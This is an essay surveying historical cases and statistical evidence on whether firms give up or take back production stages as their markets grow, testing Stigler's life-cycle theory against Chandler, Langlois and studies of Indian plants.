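The mills had no established machine makers to buy from, so each set up a workshop to build and repair its own equipment. These workshops became the American textile machinery industry, which Stigler used to illustrate his theory of the industry life cycle. At first the workshops made almost anything out of metal. The shop at Lowell, Massachusetts, was building locomotives in the 1830s. Over time the machinery firms gave up locomotives, machine tools, the design of cotton mills and selling directly to customers. When the market for cotton machinery declined in the 1920s, they began making other products, including paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators.

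The first half of this story fits the theory, because a single mill needs new machines only now and then, while a machine shop that serves many mills can keep its equipment busier. The second half fits less well, because refrigerators are a new product and not an earlier stage of making looms. Stigler did not report that cotton mills went back to building their own machines, or that the machinery firms took back mill design and selling. His evidence for the 1920s shows firms making a wider range of products when their market shrank, which is a decline in specialisation by product rather than by stage of production. The case also rests on the histories of two companies.

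### Machine tools

Machine tools are power-driven machines that cut or shape metal, such as lathes and milling machines. In the early nineteenth century, the people who needed them usually made their own. *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* gives the example of a mechanic in a textile mill who might build a lathe for his own use. It also reports that the best-known history of the early New England trade contains no evidence of machine tool companies as such.

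Rosenberg dates the change to about 1840. Until then each machine builder made many kinds of machine and sold them only nearby, because machinery was expensive to move. After 1840 many builders appeared who each made a narrow range. By 1900 Cincinnati, Philadelphia, Providence, Hartford and Worcester had ninety metalworking machinery firms between them.

Rosenberg links this to the railways, which were spreading at the same time and cut the cost of freight. Machines could travel further, so each builder's market grew, much as Smith argued about ships. British visitors who reported on American industry in 1854 still found works that did not specialise. Some made locomotives together with spinning and other machinery, and others made marine engines, hydraulic presses and cannon. The visitors attributed this partly to demand, which was "not always sufficient to occupy large works in a single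 manufacture".

Besides lowering freight costs, the railways were large customers for machinery, and they arrived while makers of guns and then sewing machines were starting to need very precise parts. A machine-tool builder in 1860 therefore had more customers within reach and more kinds of customer. Both changes enlarged the market in Smith's sense, but only the first came from transport. After 1900 the car industry became the largest buyer of machine tools, taking 25 to 30 per cent of the output.

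Users and makers of machine tools did not separate completely. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, finds that many types of firm went on inventing, making and selling machine tools between 1820 and 1930. The historian John K. Brown adds that customers had so much influence on the design of machine tools and locomotives that builders could not fully standardise them. A supplier that has to redesign its product for each customer saves less by serving many of them. Even so, machine tools come closest of the cases here to what Stigler expected, because production moved out of the firms that used the tools and the timing matches a known increase in the market.

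### The Birmingham gun trade

Birmingham was still the world's leading centre for making small arms in 1860, and its gun trade employed about 5,800 people within the borough. Stigler described how master gun-makers bought parts from independent makers and had specialists called setters-up assemble and finish the guns. Jiggers worked on the breech end of the barrel, and stockers fitted the barrel and lock into the stock and shaped it. Others hardened, polished, rifled, engraved or browned the metal, and finally the lock-freers adjusted the working parts.

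Few industries have split their stages among as many separate businesses as gunmaking. The size of the trade must have helped, since a man who only fits locks into stocks needs a great many guns to keep him busy. It also helped that the businesses were near one another. Stigler thought an industry gathers in one place partly to make its market large enough for specialists, who can seldom work closely together at a distance.

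Stigler described the Birmingham gun trade at a single date. His account is evidence that a large industry can be finely divided among firms, but not that growth divided it, because it doesn't show that gun-makers once forged their own barrels and stopped as orders grew. The closest thing to evidence about change is a comment by G. C. Allen, the historian Stigler relied on, about a later period in Birmingham. Allen found most specialisation in engineering trades whose output was growing quickly. Firms with a broad range of products were mainly very large or in trades that had lost their old markets. Allen's comment is more about the range of products a firm made than about how many stages of production it carried out.

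Meanwhile, American gun-makers were using special-purpose machines to make parts in large armouries. A British commission that visited them in 1853 was surprised to find a lathe for shaping gunstocks that seemed to be unknown in England, and the British government later bought such machines from the Ames Manufacturing Company in Massachusetts. Gun-making was therefore organised in two very different ways in the same decade.

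### Lancashire and the cotton mills abroad

Cotton gives a better test, because several countries used similar machines in markets of very different size. Rosés reports in *Subcontracting and Vertical Integration in the Spanish Cotton Industry* (2005) that in the mid-nineteenth century most English and French firms either spun or wove, while American, German and Spanish firms mostly did both. The table also gives the number of spindles in each industry, taken from Rosés for Catalonia and from Copeland for the others. Catalonia made about three quarters of Spain's cotton textiles.

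| Industry | Spindles | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1861 | 30 million | separate firms |
| France, 1867 | 6 million | separate firms |
| United States, 1860 | 5.1 million | combined firms |
| Germany, 1860 | 2 million | combined firms |
| Catalonia, 1850 | 0.5 million (machine-driven) | combined firms |

The largest industry was specialised and the two smallest were combined, as Stigler would expect. France and the United States are harder to explain, because their industries were about the same size but organised in opposite ways. Small firms might explain the French case, since a small firm gains more from sharing a supplier. Copeland says that much of the French industry worked in small plants or at home, but he says the same of Germany.

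In Lancashire, spinning and weaving became more separate as the cotton industry kept growing. Ciliberto (2010), in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?*, collected data on every cotton firm in the county from trade directories. Firms that only spun owned 64.4 per cent of the spindles in 1890, 71 per cent in 1902 and 78.8 per cent in 1910. In the 1911 figures that Stigler used, they had on average over two-fifths more spindles than firms that also wove. A weaver in Blackburn might have a spinning mill next door and another across the street, so yarn was easy to buy and cheap to move.

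Richard Marsden, writing in Manchester in 1895, described an English cotton trade that divided early, showed a temporary tendency to reunite, and then divided again, probably for good. Historians long agreed that Lancashire firms had combined spinning and weaving between 1825 and 1850. Lyons (1985), in *Vertical Integration in the British Cotton Industry, 1825–1850*, examined the records of individual firms and found no such trend. Only about one in fifteen of the firms that just spun in 1825 had added weaving by 1835. Because the industry was growing quickly in those years, this finding removes an apparent exception to Stigler's prediction, but it does not show that growth was causing firms to split up.

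Some historians emphasise causes other than market size. *Product Quality and Vertical Integration in the Early Cotton Textile Industry*, by the economic historian Peter Temin, starts from the fact that early American mills made coarse cloth and English mills fine cloth. Coarse spinning favoured integration, and American mills concentrated on coarse cloth because of a tariff that Massachusetts manufacturers had influenced. Evidence from Lancashire offers some support, since makers of coarse cloth there were also more likely to combine spinning and weaving. On this account, a bigger American market would have changed little unless the tariff changed too. Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, likewise stresses accidents of history, such as the Embargo Act of 1807. The embargo and the War of 1812 cut off British cloth, and merchants who could no longer trade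 abroad invested in mills.

Brown (1992), in *Market Organization, Protection, and Vertical Integration*, links integration in the German cotton industry to poorly developed markets for cotton, yarn and cloth. German weavers who bought yarn faced price swings that English weavers could largely avoid, and weaving firms responded by adding spinning and making a wider range of cloth. This argument still concerns the extent of the market, but it depends more on the number of buyers and sellers than on the cost of running spindles. Brown thinks tariffs may have added to the problem by affecting how these markets developed. Gregg (2020), in *Vertical and horizontal integration in Imperial Russian cotton textiles, 1894–1900*, notes that a firm facing a thin market may want to integrate but be unable to find the capital.

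Spain fits the life cycle least well, because Catalan firms went from buying yarn to making it between 1840 and 1860, while their industry was growing. Between 1841 and 1850 the number of machine-driven spindles rose by two thirds and the number of power looms rose twenty-five-fold. Rosés attributes the integration mainly to the danger of hold-up. Power looms needed strong yarn, and a weaver in a district with only a few spinners depended on them. Firms were more likely to integrate if they were large, had modern machinery or were in a district dominated by a few producers. Merchants continued to supply raw cotton and sell cloth, and specialised firms continued to finish it, because these dealings were less risky.

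As the industry grew, firms specialised in England but integrated in Catalonia. Both outcomes make sense if integration depends on how many suppliers a firm can choose from, because Catalonia was adopting machines faster than it was gaining independent spinners. On that account, however, an industry can grow for decades and change its methods completely before it reaches the second phase of the cycle.

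Some historians have doubted that Lancashire's specialisation was a sensible choice. From the 1880s mills could replace the mule, an older spinning machine, with the faster ring frame, but Lancashire was slow to do so. The economic historian William Lazonick blamed the separation of spinning from weaving. Ring frames wound yarn on heavy wooden bobbins that were expensive to ship, so he argued that only a firm that wove its own yarn would find them worthwhile. If he was right, firms stayed specialised because they were stuck with that arrangement, rather than because it was the cheapest.

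Ciliberto found that 23 of the 25 Lancashire firms with ring frames in 1890 only spun. Very few firms changed their structure when they adopted ring frames, and most of those that did gave up a stage. After 1902, though, about half of the new adopters were combined firms, which both spun and wove. Ciliberto's explanation is that ring frames worked especially well with the new automatic looms, and that only combined firms could fully exploit the saving. A new machine could therefore have shifted the advantage back towards integration even in the most specialised cotton industry in the world. The shift does not seem to have been decisive, since Japanese mills captured world markets in the 1920s and 1930s with ring frames, and combined firms never wove more than 30 per cent of Japan's yarn.

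### Cars and aluminium

American carmakers began by buying their parts from other firms. In 1903 the new Ford Motor Company got its engines, transmissions and axles from the Dodge brothers' machine shop in Detroit and did little more than assemble cars. By the late 1920s Ford made its own steel and glass and owned iron mines, forests and a railway.

This is the reverse of the order Stigler described. In his account, young industries are unfamiliar to the rest of the economy, but this was less true of carmaking in 1903. Many bicycle factories were switching to cars, and bicycle makers had already worked out how to make accurate ball bearings and light steel tubing. A new industry whose parts resemble those of older industries can buy from outside suppliers from the start, as machine builders' customers did.

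Why Ford then took over so many stages is more disputed. Oliver Williamson thought that some manufacturers, Ford among them, had assumed that more integration is always better. The business historian Alfred Chandler replied that suppliers at the time could not deliver a steady flow of new and highly specialised parts. Ford's size is another reason, and it doesn't depend on a mistake by Ford or a failure by suppliers. The market had grown, but much of the growth had gone to Ford, which made about half of all American cars in the early 1920s. Smaller firms save money by buying from a specialist because they share its fixed costs with other buyers. A firm that needs as much of a part as any specialist could hope to sell cannot save money this way.

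The number of suppliers grew later. Langlois notes that a trade in spare parts developed in the 1920s, as millions of cars grew old and their designs became similar enough for outsiders to copy the parts. In the 1990s Chrysler led American carmakers in relying more on outside firms, and General Motors and Ford turned their parts divisions into separate companies, Delphi and Visteon. American carmakers had moved from buying parts to making them and back again, and the market was far larger at each step, so market size alone cannot explain both moves.

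The aluminium industry began vertically integrated, as Stigler's theory predicts. The company that became Alcoa started production in 1888, when few manufacturers knew how to use the metal, and it made cooking pots itself because established makers were slow to adopt aluminium. The market then grew enormously, but Alcoa continued to mine ore, refine it, smelt it and roll sheet. Its patents, and later its position as the only American producer of new aluminium, kept rivals out until the Second World War. After the war, Reynolds and Kaiser took over government-built smelters and also integrated. Each stage needs a very large plant, and refineries are designed for particular ores, so even a big market had room for only a few firms at each stage, and specialised firms would have depended on one another.

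### Chandler's explanation

Chandler made the strongest historical case against the idea that growing markets split firms up. In *The Visible Hand* (1977) he described how large American corporations came to run many successive stages of production and distribution in the late nineteenth century. The title is a response to Smith's invisible hand, since Chandler thought that salaried managers had replaced the market in coordinating much of American industry.

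Before the Civil War, independent merchants connected farmers, craftsmen and customers. They sold whatever was profitable, from coffee to iron, because trade in any one good was too small to support them. Then the railway and the telegraph joined hundreds of local markets. Between 1869 and 1902, the cost of sending wheat from Chicago to New York by lake and rail fell by 72 per cent. Manufacturers could now use large machines and plants whose costs were low only if they ran close to capacity.

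In a hypothetical example, a slaughterhouse costs $1,000 a day in buildings, machines and staff, plus $1 for each animal, and a local butcher can do the work for $3 an animal. At 1,000 animals a day, the slaughterhouse's cost is $2 an animal. If late trains or a shortage of ice cut the number to 400, the cost rises to $3.50, and the butcher is cheaper. Chandler called the rate at which materials move through a plant "throughput", and concluded that keeping it high required managers with authority over supply, production and selling.

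The meatpacker Gustavus Swift is a well-known example of vertical integration. In the 1870s cattle travelled east alive. Swift saw that it would be cheaper to slaughter them in the West, on a line where each man made one cut, and to ship only the meat. That required refrigerated railway cars, ice along the route and cold stores in eastern cities. Swift took on much of this work himself.

Economists disagree about why Swift secured his own supply of ice. Some think he feared hold-up, because the owner of the only icehouse near a railway stop could have charged him any price. Langlois objects that ice was an ordinary product which Swift could have got elsewhere in time, so the threat would have been weak. Swift needed to avoid interruptions of any kind, including those caused by an icehouse owner's incompetence.

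Large manufacturers also stopped using independent wholesalers. Wholesalers make money by handling more goods than any one of their customers does, but the new manufacturers were shipping as much as the wholesalers could handle or more. John D. Rockefeller said of Standard Oil that "we could not rely upon the usual trade channels then existing". Stigler's reasoning about shared costs points towards integration where growth makes each firm much bigger, although he did not draw that conclusion.

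### Langlois's reply

In *The vanishing hand*, Langlois accepts most of this but disagrees about how long it lasted. He thinks Smith and Young were right about the long run, and that Chandler's corporations were a "temporary episode" in a continuing division of labour. Technology, markets and institutions change at different speeds. In the 1880s factories suddenly needed a fast and reliable flow of materials that the markets of the day could not provide, so managers provided it. Markets later became able to do so as they gained more traders, common standards and better ways of sharing risk. Firms then found it profitable to hand stages of production over to other firms.

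Langlois draws this as a path on a diagram. One axis measures how thick markets are, and the other how urgently production needs protection from interruptions. The path rises steeply at first, as new technology makes interruptions costly, and enters the region where managing a stage is cheaper than buying its output. It then levels off and falls while markets keep thickening, and leaves that region. He dates the entry to 1880 and the exit to 1990, and says both dates are more or less arbitrary.

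By 2002 Langlois had many examples of firms giving up stages of production. IBM had sold its American computer assembly operations to Sanmina-SCI, which assembles electronics for other companies. Drug companies were paying outside firms to run clinical trials. Many chip companies designed their chips and had factories in Taiwan make them. He writes that if Swift were starting again, he could hire one of several logistics companies to move his ice. Suppliers like these work for many customers in several industries, which protects them when one customer's orders fall.

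In the 1980s, when most large companies were shedding stages of production, Nicolas Hayek combined much of the fragmented Swiss watch industry into one corporation. Japanese electronic watches had made Swiss skills in mechanical movements obsolete, and Langlois thinks that only central control could rearrange the industry fast enough. Stigler's theory could also explain the case, since it holds that firms in a declining industry take back work when their suppliers no longer have enough orders. Langlois's explanation fits better, because Hayek was building a new kind of watchmaker.

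### What evidence would decide between them

Chandler and Langlois agree about why the large corporations arose, so evidence from before 1920 cannot help decide between their accounts. Langlois also points out that one can read Chandler as explaining only that period, in which case they hardly disagree. Langlois's account conflicts with the stronger claim that high-volume industries are better run under a single management in any period.

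The break-ups of the 1980s and 1990s do not settle the matter, because two things changed together. Markets became thicker, and in some industries the efficient plant became smaller. New gas turbines, for example, let small power stations compete with large ones. A defender of Chandler could say that corporations gave up stages of production where throughput had stopped mattering. Better evidence comes from industries where plants stayed large and expensive while the number of buyers grew. Chip making is one, since chip factories are among the most expensive plants in any industry and are ruinous to run half empty. Yet many chip designers use factories owned by other companies, and those factories stay full by serving many designers. This favours both Langlois and Stigler.

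American corporations stayed integrated through the 1950s and 1960s, when their markets were far larger than in 1880. Langlois attributes the delay to habit, government regulation and weak foreign competition after the war. This may be true, but he could explain any integrated firm in a thick market the same way, as one that has not changed yet. Timing could help test his account, because regulation ended and imports arrived at different dates in different industries. If he is right, firms in each industry should have begun to give up stages soon after those dates, starting with the stages that had the most outside suppliers.

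Both sides have mostly chosen their evidence one company at a time, though they did not have to. Stigler mocked his opponents for relying on a handful of giant companies, but his own cases are two machinery companies and one district of Birmingham. Langlois's examples from the 1990s are companies that had already made news by giving up stages of production. A supporter of integration could match them with Ford, Alcoa and Standard Oil. The cotton comparison is less selective because it covers whole national industries, including those of France and Catalonia, which do not fit the theory well.

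## Statistical tests of the prediction

Testing Stigler's prediction on hundreds of industries at once prevents economists from picking only the convenient ones, but it requires a measure of how integrated each plant or firm is. Company accounts and censuses do not contain one, so economists have to work it out from what firms buy, what they sell and which plants they own. Some of the disagreement between their results comes from how they do this.

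### Putting a number on integration

A common measure of vertical integration is value added divided by sales. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods from other firms. Suppose a shirt sells for £6 and contains £3 of cloth, which a weaver makes from £1 of yarn. A shirtmaker that buys the cloth has a ratio of 50 per cent, while one that buys yarn and weaves its own cloth has a ratio of 83 per cent.

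The ratio also depends on where a firm stands in the chain. A farmer who buys nothing and sells £2 of cotton has a ratio of 100 per cent. If a spinner adds £2 to its value and a weaver adds another £2, their ratios are 50 and 33 per cent, although each of the three performs one stage. In American meat packing, value added was only about 11 per cent of sales in 1992 (Fally 2012, *Production Staging*). Most of the price of meat is the price of the animal, so even a highly integrated meatpacker like Swift could have a low ratio.

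Price changes can also distort the ratio. If the price of the cloth in the example falls to £2 and the shirt still sells for £6, the shirtmaker's ratio rises from 50 to 67 per cent, though the firm does the same work as before. Some economists instead use purchased inputs as a share of sales, but this share is 100 per cent minus the value-added ratio, so it has the same faults.

Another method, which Aghion and colleagues used for Britain, counts a firm as integrated if it owns plants in two industries and one industry supplies the other. Fally objects that the result depends on how statisticians classify goods. If yarn and cloth fall into one category, a firm that spins and weaves looks the same as one that only weaves. The method also does not show whether a firm's plants supply one another, and Atalay and colleagues found that in America they mostly do not.

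Boehm and Oberfield use a measure they call vertical span, which comes closer to counting stages. It is the average distance, in production steps, between a plant's product and everything the plant buys, weighted by cost. Suppose shirtmakers as a group spend 70 per cent of their materials budget on cloth and 30 per cent on yarn, and weavers use only yarn. Cloth is then one step from shirts. Yarn is one step away when a shirtmaker buys it directly and two steps away when it arrives as cloth, so its average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 steps. A shirtmaker that buys only cloth has a span of 1, one that buys only yarn has a span of 1.7, and one that spends equally on both has a span of 1.35.

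Real supply chains are longer. In the Indian data, fabric is on average 1.66 steps from cotton shirts, yarn 2.58, ginned cotton 3.44 and raw cotton 4.09.

Vertical span has its own faults. The distance between two goods depends on what other firms do. If more shirtmakers took up weaving, so that shirtmakers as a group spent equally on cloth and yarn, yarn would be only 1.5 steps from shirts. A plant that had always woven its own cloth would then seem less integrated than before, so Boehm and Oberfield mostly compare plants that make the same product. They also leave out plants with several products, because it is hard to say which input went into which product. The measure covers only materials, so it does not show whether a shirtmaker runs its own shops or lends to its customers, which Stigler also counted as stages.

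### Counting companies

Stigler had two surveys of American companies with more than one manufacturing plant. In 1919, 602 of 4,635 such companies, or 13.0 per cent, had plants that made successive products, so that one plant's output was another's raw material. In 1937 the figure was 565 of 5,625, or 10.0 per cent. Among companies with plants in two or more industries, the share fell from 34.4 to 27.5 per cent.

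Stigler called these data inconclusive. Companies with several plants had probably grown in importance between the two surveys, so integrated firms might have made a larger share of all goods even though they were a smaller share of companies. The 1937 list was also more complete. The 565 integrated companies on it would be 12.2 per cent of the 4,635 companies on the earlier list, so most of the fall from 13.0 to 10.0 per cent comes from the longer list rather than a drop in the number of integrated companies. The totals also do not show whether, as the theory predicts, integration fell in the industries that grew and rose in those that shrank.

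In a footnote Stigler compared the 17 industries with the highest ratio of value added to the value of their products in 1939 with the 17 that had the lowest. The high-ratio industries had 16,540 wage earners on average and the low-ratio industries had 44,449. By this measure the smaller industries were more integrated, but Stigler described the ratio as crude. An industry near the start of a supply chain has a high ratio even if its firms perform only one stage of production.

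David Levy (1984) related integration to the growth of demand and reported support for Stigler. Thomas Holmes (1999), in *Localization of Industry and Vertical Disintegration*, compared American plants in the same industry but in different places. Plants with many others from their industry nearby spent more on purchased inputs relative to sales. Because plants in the same industry are at a similar point in the production chain, this comparison avoids much of the problem with the ratio. But plants that prefer to buy their inputs have good reason to locate near suppliers, so the pattern does not show that clustering causes plants to give up stages of production.

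### Doctors, lawyers and job titles

Doctors and lawyers mostly serve people nearby, so their market is roughly the size of their town. Boehm and Oberfield mention several studies that use this fact. James Baumgardner (1988) found that physicians perform a narrower range of tasks where the local labour market is larger. Luis Garicano and Thomas Hubbard (2009) found that in larger markets more lawyers work in firms that specialise in one field. Other economists found that rare specialist occupations are unusually common in large French cities, and that Brazilian manufacturers in cities hire people from more occupations.

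These results support Smith. The small-town doctor who treats everything is much like the country carpenter who also made wheels and ploughs. But Stigler's prediction concerns the stages that a firm performs, and a law firm that handles only divorces has narrowed its range of services without passing any stage to another firm. The Brazilian manufacturers may even have done the opposite of what Stigler expected, since a firm that hires people from more occupations has divided its work more finely internally.

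The same gap between Smith and Stigler appears in American history. *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor* (Carollo, Cohen and Huang, 2025) uses the job titles that people gave to census takers between 1860 and 1940. Occupations became much more varied, and workers were more specialised where the market was larger. Specialisation also went together with new technology and higher productivity. In the same decades, the large corporations Chandler described took over successive stages of production. Workers' jobs can thus become narrower as the market grows while firms become more integrated.

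### Indian factories and the tariff cuts

Boehm and Oberfield follow individual plants as demand changes for reasons outside the plants' control. Their data come from India's Annual Survey of Industries, which covers all formal factories with more than 100 employees and a sample of smaller ones. The factories list what they buy and sell in about 5,500 product categories. The surveys run from 1989 to 2015, with some gaps in the 1990s.

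India protected its manufacturers for decades with import licences and high tariffs. After a currency crisis in 1991, the government abolished most of the licences and began to cut tariffs, and by 1997 the average tariff had fallen from 113 per cent to about 35 per cent. The cuts varied a great deal because some industries had been far more protected than others and the new rates were much more even. Officials had set the old rates long before, so the size of an industry's tariff cut probably had little to do with how well it was doing at the time. Plants whose products lost their protection faced cheaper imports and sold less.

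Before using the tariffs, Boehm and Oberfield looked at simple correlations. Plants in richer districts had shorter spans than other plants in their industry, and spans fell more in states that grew faster. The estimates imply that when a state's income per head doubles relative to other states, the span of a plant there falls by about 0.04 or 0.05, which is small compared with the 0.7 difference between buying cloth and weaving it in the shirt example.

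Larger plants also had shorter spans. Among plants that make the same product in the same district and year, the estimates imply that a shirtmaker with a span of 1.7 sells about a quarter less than one with a span of 1. This does not show that size makes a plant buy more, because buying could instead make a plant larger. A plant that buys cloth instead of weaving it can move its weavers to sewing and sell more shirts with the same workforce.

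Tariffs help here because a tariff cut on shirts changes how many shirts a plant can sell before the plant itself changes anything. Boehm and Oberfield first compared each plant's sales and span over the years, and found that when sales halved, span rose by only 0.013. They then repeated the comparison using only the changes in sales predicted by tariffs on the plant's product. Halving sales now raised span by between 0.17 and 0.35, depending on which other factors they controlled for. In the shirt example, that is a quarter to a half of the way from buying cloth to weaving it.

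These larger estimates are imprecise. All are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so if sales had no effect on span, chance alone would produce estimates this far from zero in up to one case in ten. Economists usually require no more than one in twenty. The smallest estimate is compatible with anything from almost no effect to an effect twice the estimate.

The estimates are also 13 to 27 times larger than those from the simple comparison. Tariffs predicted sales only moderately well, and this method can exaggerate an effect when the outside cause is a weak predictor. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

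Most of these shocks reduced demand, so the Indian evidence bears mainly on the last part of Stigler's cycle, in which firms that lose sales take production stages back in-house. The industrial histories offered little evidence on this part. The estimates cover growth only in a relative sense, because they compare plants over the same years, and a plant whose tariff fell less than most counts as having gained demand.

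Stiebale and Vencappa (2018), in *Import Competition and Vertical Integration*, found a similar result in other data on Indian manufacturers. Lower tariffs on firms' products led them to integrate more. This happened mainly among larger firms, firms that sold mostly in India and makers of fairly standard goods. Makers of standard goods are likely to lose the most sales to imports, so this pattern is consistent with lost sales causing the integration.

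Plants may have integrated because competition got tougher, rather than because their market got smaller. The tariff cuts also raised firms' productivity, by 39 per cent according to a summary of the study, ITIF's *Reduced tariffs between 1989 and 2011 induced Indian firms to increase their productivity* (2018). Managers who face foreign competition for the first time may reorganise the whole factory, and that may include doing more stages in-house. Neither study can fully separate the two causes, because a tariff cut increases competition and shrinks the plants' market at the same time.

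Boehm and Oberfield have not published a final version of their paper. According to the July 2022 draft, part of the estimation was still in progress. In early 2025 Boehm listed a November 2022 version, whose abstract states the same findings.

### Why growing plants buy more

The Indian plants that grew bought more of their inputs. This goes against the simple cost rule, in which a growing firm has less reason to buy because it can spread the fixed cost of a machine over more units.

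Boehm and Oberfield explain this by the cost of looking for suppliers. In their model, a firm that searches harder finds more possible suppliers and gets a better offer. The cost of the search does not depend on how much the firm then buys, so searching is most profitable for firms that sell a lot. Searching can get a firm a better price on either cloth or yarn, but a shirtmaker that buys yarn also has to pay weavers, and searching does not lower their wages.

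In an invented example, a shirtmaker spends £2 to weave the cloth for one shirt, £1 on yarn and £1 on wages, and its best current offer for finished cloth is £2.10. A search costing £400 a year would find a supplier of either cloth or yarn that is 20 per cent cheaper.

| | Without a search | After a £400 search for that input |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving in-house, per shirt | £2.00 | £1.80 |
| Buying cloth, per shirt | £2.10 | £1.68 |

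A search for cloth saves 32 pence a shirt compared with weaving without a search. A firm that makes 1,000 shirts would save £320, less than the search costs, so it goes on weaving. At 2,000 shirts it would save £640, so it searches, finds a cheaper weaver and closes its weaving room. A search for yarn would have saved it only £400 and left it no better off.

The cost rule and the model differ in which cost is fixed. In the rule, it is the cost of the machine, so growth makes weaving in-house cheaper. In the model, it is the cost of a search, and weaving has no fixed cost, so growth lowers the search cost per shirt but not the weaving cost per shirt. Both kinds of cost exist, and which matters more presumably depends on the stage of production. A shirtmaker can add looms a few at a time, but an aluminium company cannot add smelting capacity in small amounts. The Indian results are averages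 over many industries, so a fixed production cost could still dominate in some of them.

Boehm and Oberfield also consider other explanations. If the main obstacle to buying were a fixed cost for each supplier, as in some models of coordination, plants would take on more suppliers as demand grew, but they used fewer kinds of input. For example, a shirtmaker that weaves its own cloth may need yarn, starch and dye, but only cloth once it starts buying it. If each stage done in-house had a fixed cost, as in the cost rule, growing plants would do more stages themselves, but they did fewer.

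Boehm and Oberfield have more trouble ruling out limits on management as the explanation. Suppose a factory's owner can supervise only fifty people. If orders grow, the owner may move the weavers to sewing and buy cloth from outside. This is close to Stigler's view that stages of production compete for a manager's attention. Under this explanation, making one more shirt becomes more expensive as demand grows, whereas under the search explanation it becomes cheaper. The Indian cost data are too noisy to show which is right. Boehm and Oberfield point to Argentine firms that lost preferential access to the United States and then also sold less to other countries, as one would expect if their costs rose when they shrank.

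A study of India uses a larger version of its model to simulate doubling an economy's workforce. In the simulation, prices fall by 27 per cent as firms find better suppliers and new firms enter. The figure depends on several values that were assumed or taken from other work, so it illustrates the model more than it measures the effect in India.

### Effects on neighbouring industries

Young's idea that one industry's growth enlarges the market for others is hard to test, because industries tend to grow together for many reasons. The tariff cuts allow a test in reverse. Suppose the government cuts the tariff on bedsheets but not on shirts. Sheetmakers lose sales and order less cloth, and some weavers close. Shirtmakers keep their protection but have fewer weavers to buy from.

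Boehm and Oberfield used tariffs on the other industries that buy an input to predict how many producers of that input would remain. They then estimated how the number of producers affected the plants that use the input. Halving the number of producers in the state reduced a plant's sales by about 3 to 5 per cent. These estimates are more precise than those for span and are significant at the 5 per cent level or better.

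The result fits Young's theory, though Boehm and Oberfield note that two mechanisms could produce it. Weavers may have higher costs when they sell less cloth, because they spread the cost of their looms over fewer yards. Or shirtmakers may find it harder to get the right cloth when there are fewer weavers, even if each weaver's costs stay the same. The test concerns only sales, so it does not show that the shirtmakers went back to weaving. In the model, more of them do, because it is less worthwhile to search for a weaver when there are fewer of them.

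Arnarson, Buus and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Together and Apart*, link data on international sales between individual firms to records of the people each firm employs. When demand for a firm's products rose, it traded more with its trading partners, and its workforce became less like theirs. This would happen, for example, if a shirtmaker laid off its weavers while its cloth supplier hired more. In their model, firms expand by passing tasks to suppliers, and ending all such outsourcing would reduce average labour productivity by 25 per cent. Comparing workforces also avoids a problem with measuring outsourcing by spending on inputs, which can rise merely because prices do.

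### Shorter chains in America

Fally asked how many plants contribute in sequence to a product. The answer for the United States seems at first to contradict Stigler's prediction.

Fally uses official tables of what each industry buys from every other. A product made without purchased inputs has an index of 1. For any other product, the index is 1 plus the sum of its inputs' indexes, each multiplied by that input's share of the product's price. Suppose a spinner grows its own cotton and sells yarn for £1, a weaver turns the yarn into cloth worth £2, and a shirtmaker turns the cloth into a shirt worth £4. The index is 1 for yarn, 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 for cloth and 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 for the shirt. If the shirtmaker did its own weaving, it would buy £1 of yarn for a £4 shirt, and the shirt's index would fall to 1 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25.

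The average index for American farm, mining and manufactured goods, excluding petroleum, fell from 2 to 1.6 between 1947 and 2002. The average for the whole economy fell by more than 10 per cent. The American market grew enormously in those years, so on Stigler's theory production should have been split among more plants.

But the index can fall even when no plant takes over a stage. If the shirtmaker spends more on design and advertising and sells the same shirt for £8, the cloth is only a quarter of the price, and the index falls from 1.75 to 1.375. Value did shift towards industries close to the final customer, and industries that advertise heavily or employ many skilled people grew faster. Fally estimates that such characteristics explain about half of the shift.

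That cannot be the whole explanation, because the index for the same farm, mining and manufactured goods fell by about 0.27 between 1967 and 1992. About 0.23 of that fall happened within industries rather than because people bought different goods. Cheaper inputs did not cause it, since the fall within industries was slightly larger when Fally removed the effect of price changes. American plants therefore used fewer purchased inputs for each unit of output.

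Firms may have bought less from their suppliers, relative to what they produced, because they took over some of the suppliers' stages of production, which would count against Stigler. They may also have wasted less, as a carmaker does when it cuts more doors from each sheet of steel. Fally's index does not distinguish the two. Almost two thirds of the fall in the index within industries came between 1967 and 1972, and none came between 1987 and 1992. The effect of a growing market would presumably be steadier, whether it lengthened production chains or shortened them.

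Fally's index also counts plants regardless of who owns them. When IBM sold its assembly plants to Sanmina-SCI, the number of plants in the chain stayed the same. The break-ups of large corporations that Langlois described could therefore have happened on any scale without affecting the index. Replacing an American supplier with a foreign one would not change it either. Imports would lengthen the chain only if they replaced something a plant used to make itself. Fally found a small effect of this kind, which disappeared in more careful estimates.

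One detail supports Stigler's prediction. Industries that spend heavily on research had shorter chains, but these lengthened relative to other industries' chains between 1967 and 1992. Fally suggests that innovative industries may hand over more stages to other firms as they mature. However, the industry characteristics in this comparison explain only about 12 per cent of the differences and do not explain why chains became shorter overall.

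Fally's results weaken the idea that market growth always splits production up, since something else outweighed its effect in America for decades. They do not refute the narrower claim that, other things being equal, a plant with more demand buys more of its inputs instead of making them. Testing that claim requires comparing plants whose demand changed with plants whose demand did not. The Indian study makes this comparison, which is impossible with a national average over fifty years.

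### Work, plants and owners

The results are most consistent for workers. Doctors, lawyers and census respondents are more specialised in larger markets, across several countries and two centuries. The evidence for plants is good but thinner. Indian plants performed fewer stages of production when demand rose and more when it fell, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for firms is weakest, because most of the data record what a plant buys but not who owns the seller. If a growing company closed its weaving room and opened a separate weaving mill, its plants would look more specialised even though the company was as integrated as before. Atalay and colleagues found that plants seldom supply other plants in the same firm, which makes this less likely, but their data are American.

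Market size is not the only predictor of integration. In an earlier paper, *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs* (2020), Boehm and Oberfield found that Indian plants in industries that need custom-made inputs appear more integrated in states with slow courts. Fally found that production chains were shorter for specialised American products, and found no link between chain length and the share of an industry controlled by its four largest firms. Both results fit the theories of Coase and Williamson, in which firms make inputs themselves when buying them is too risky. A large market does less to encourage vertical disintegration when buyers cannot enforce contracts with its suppliers.

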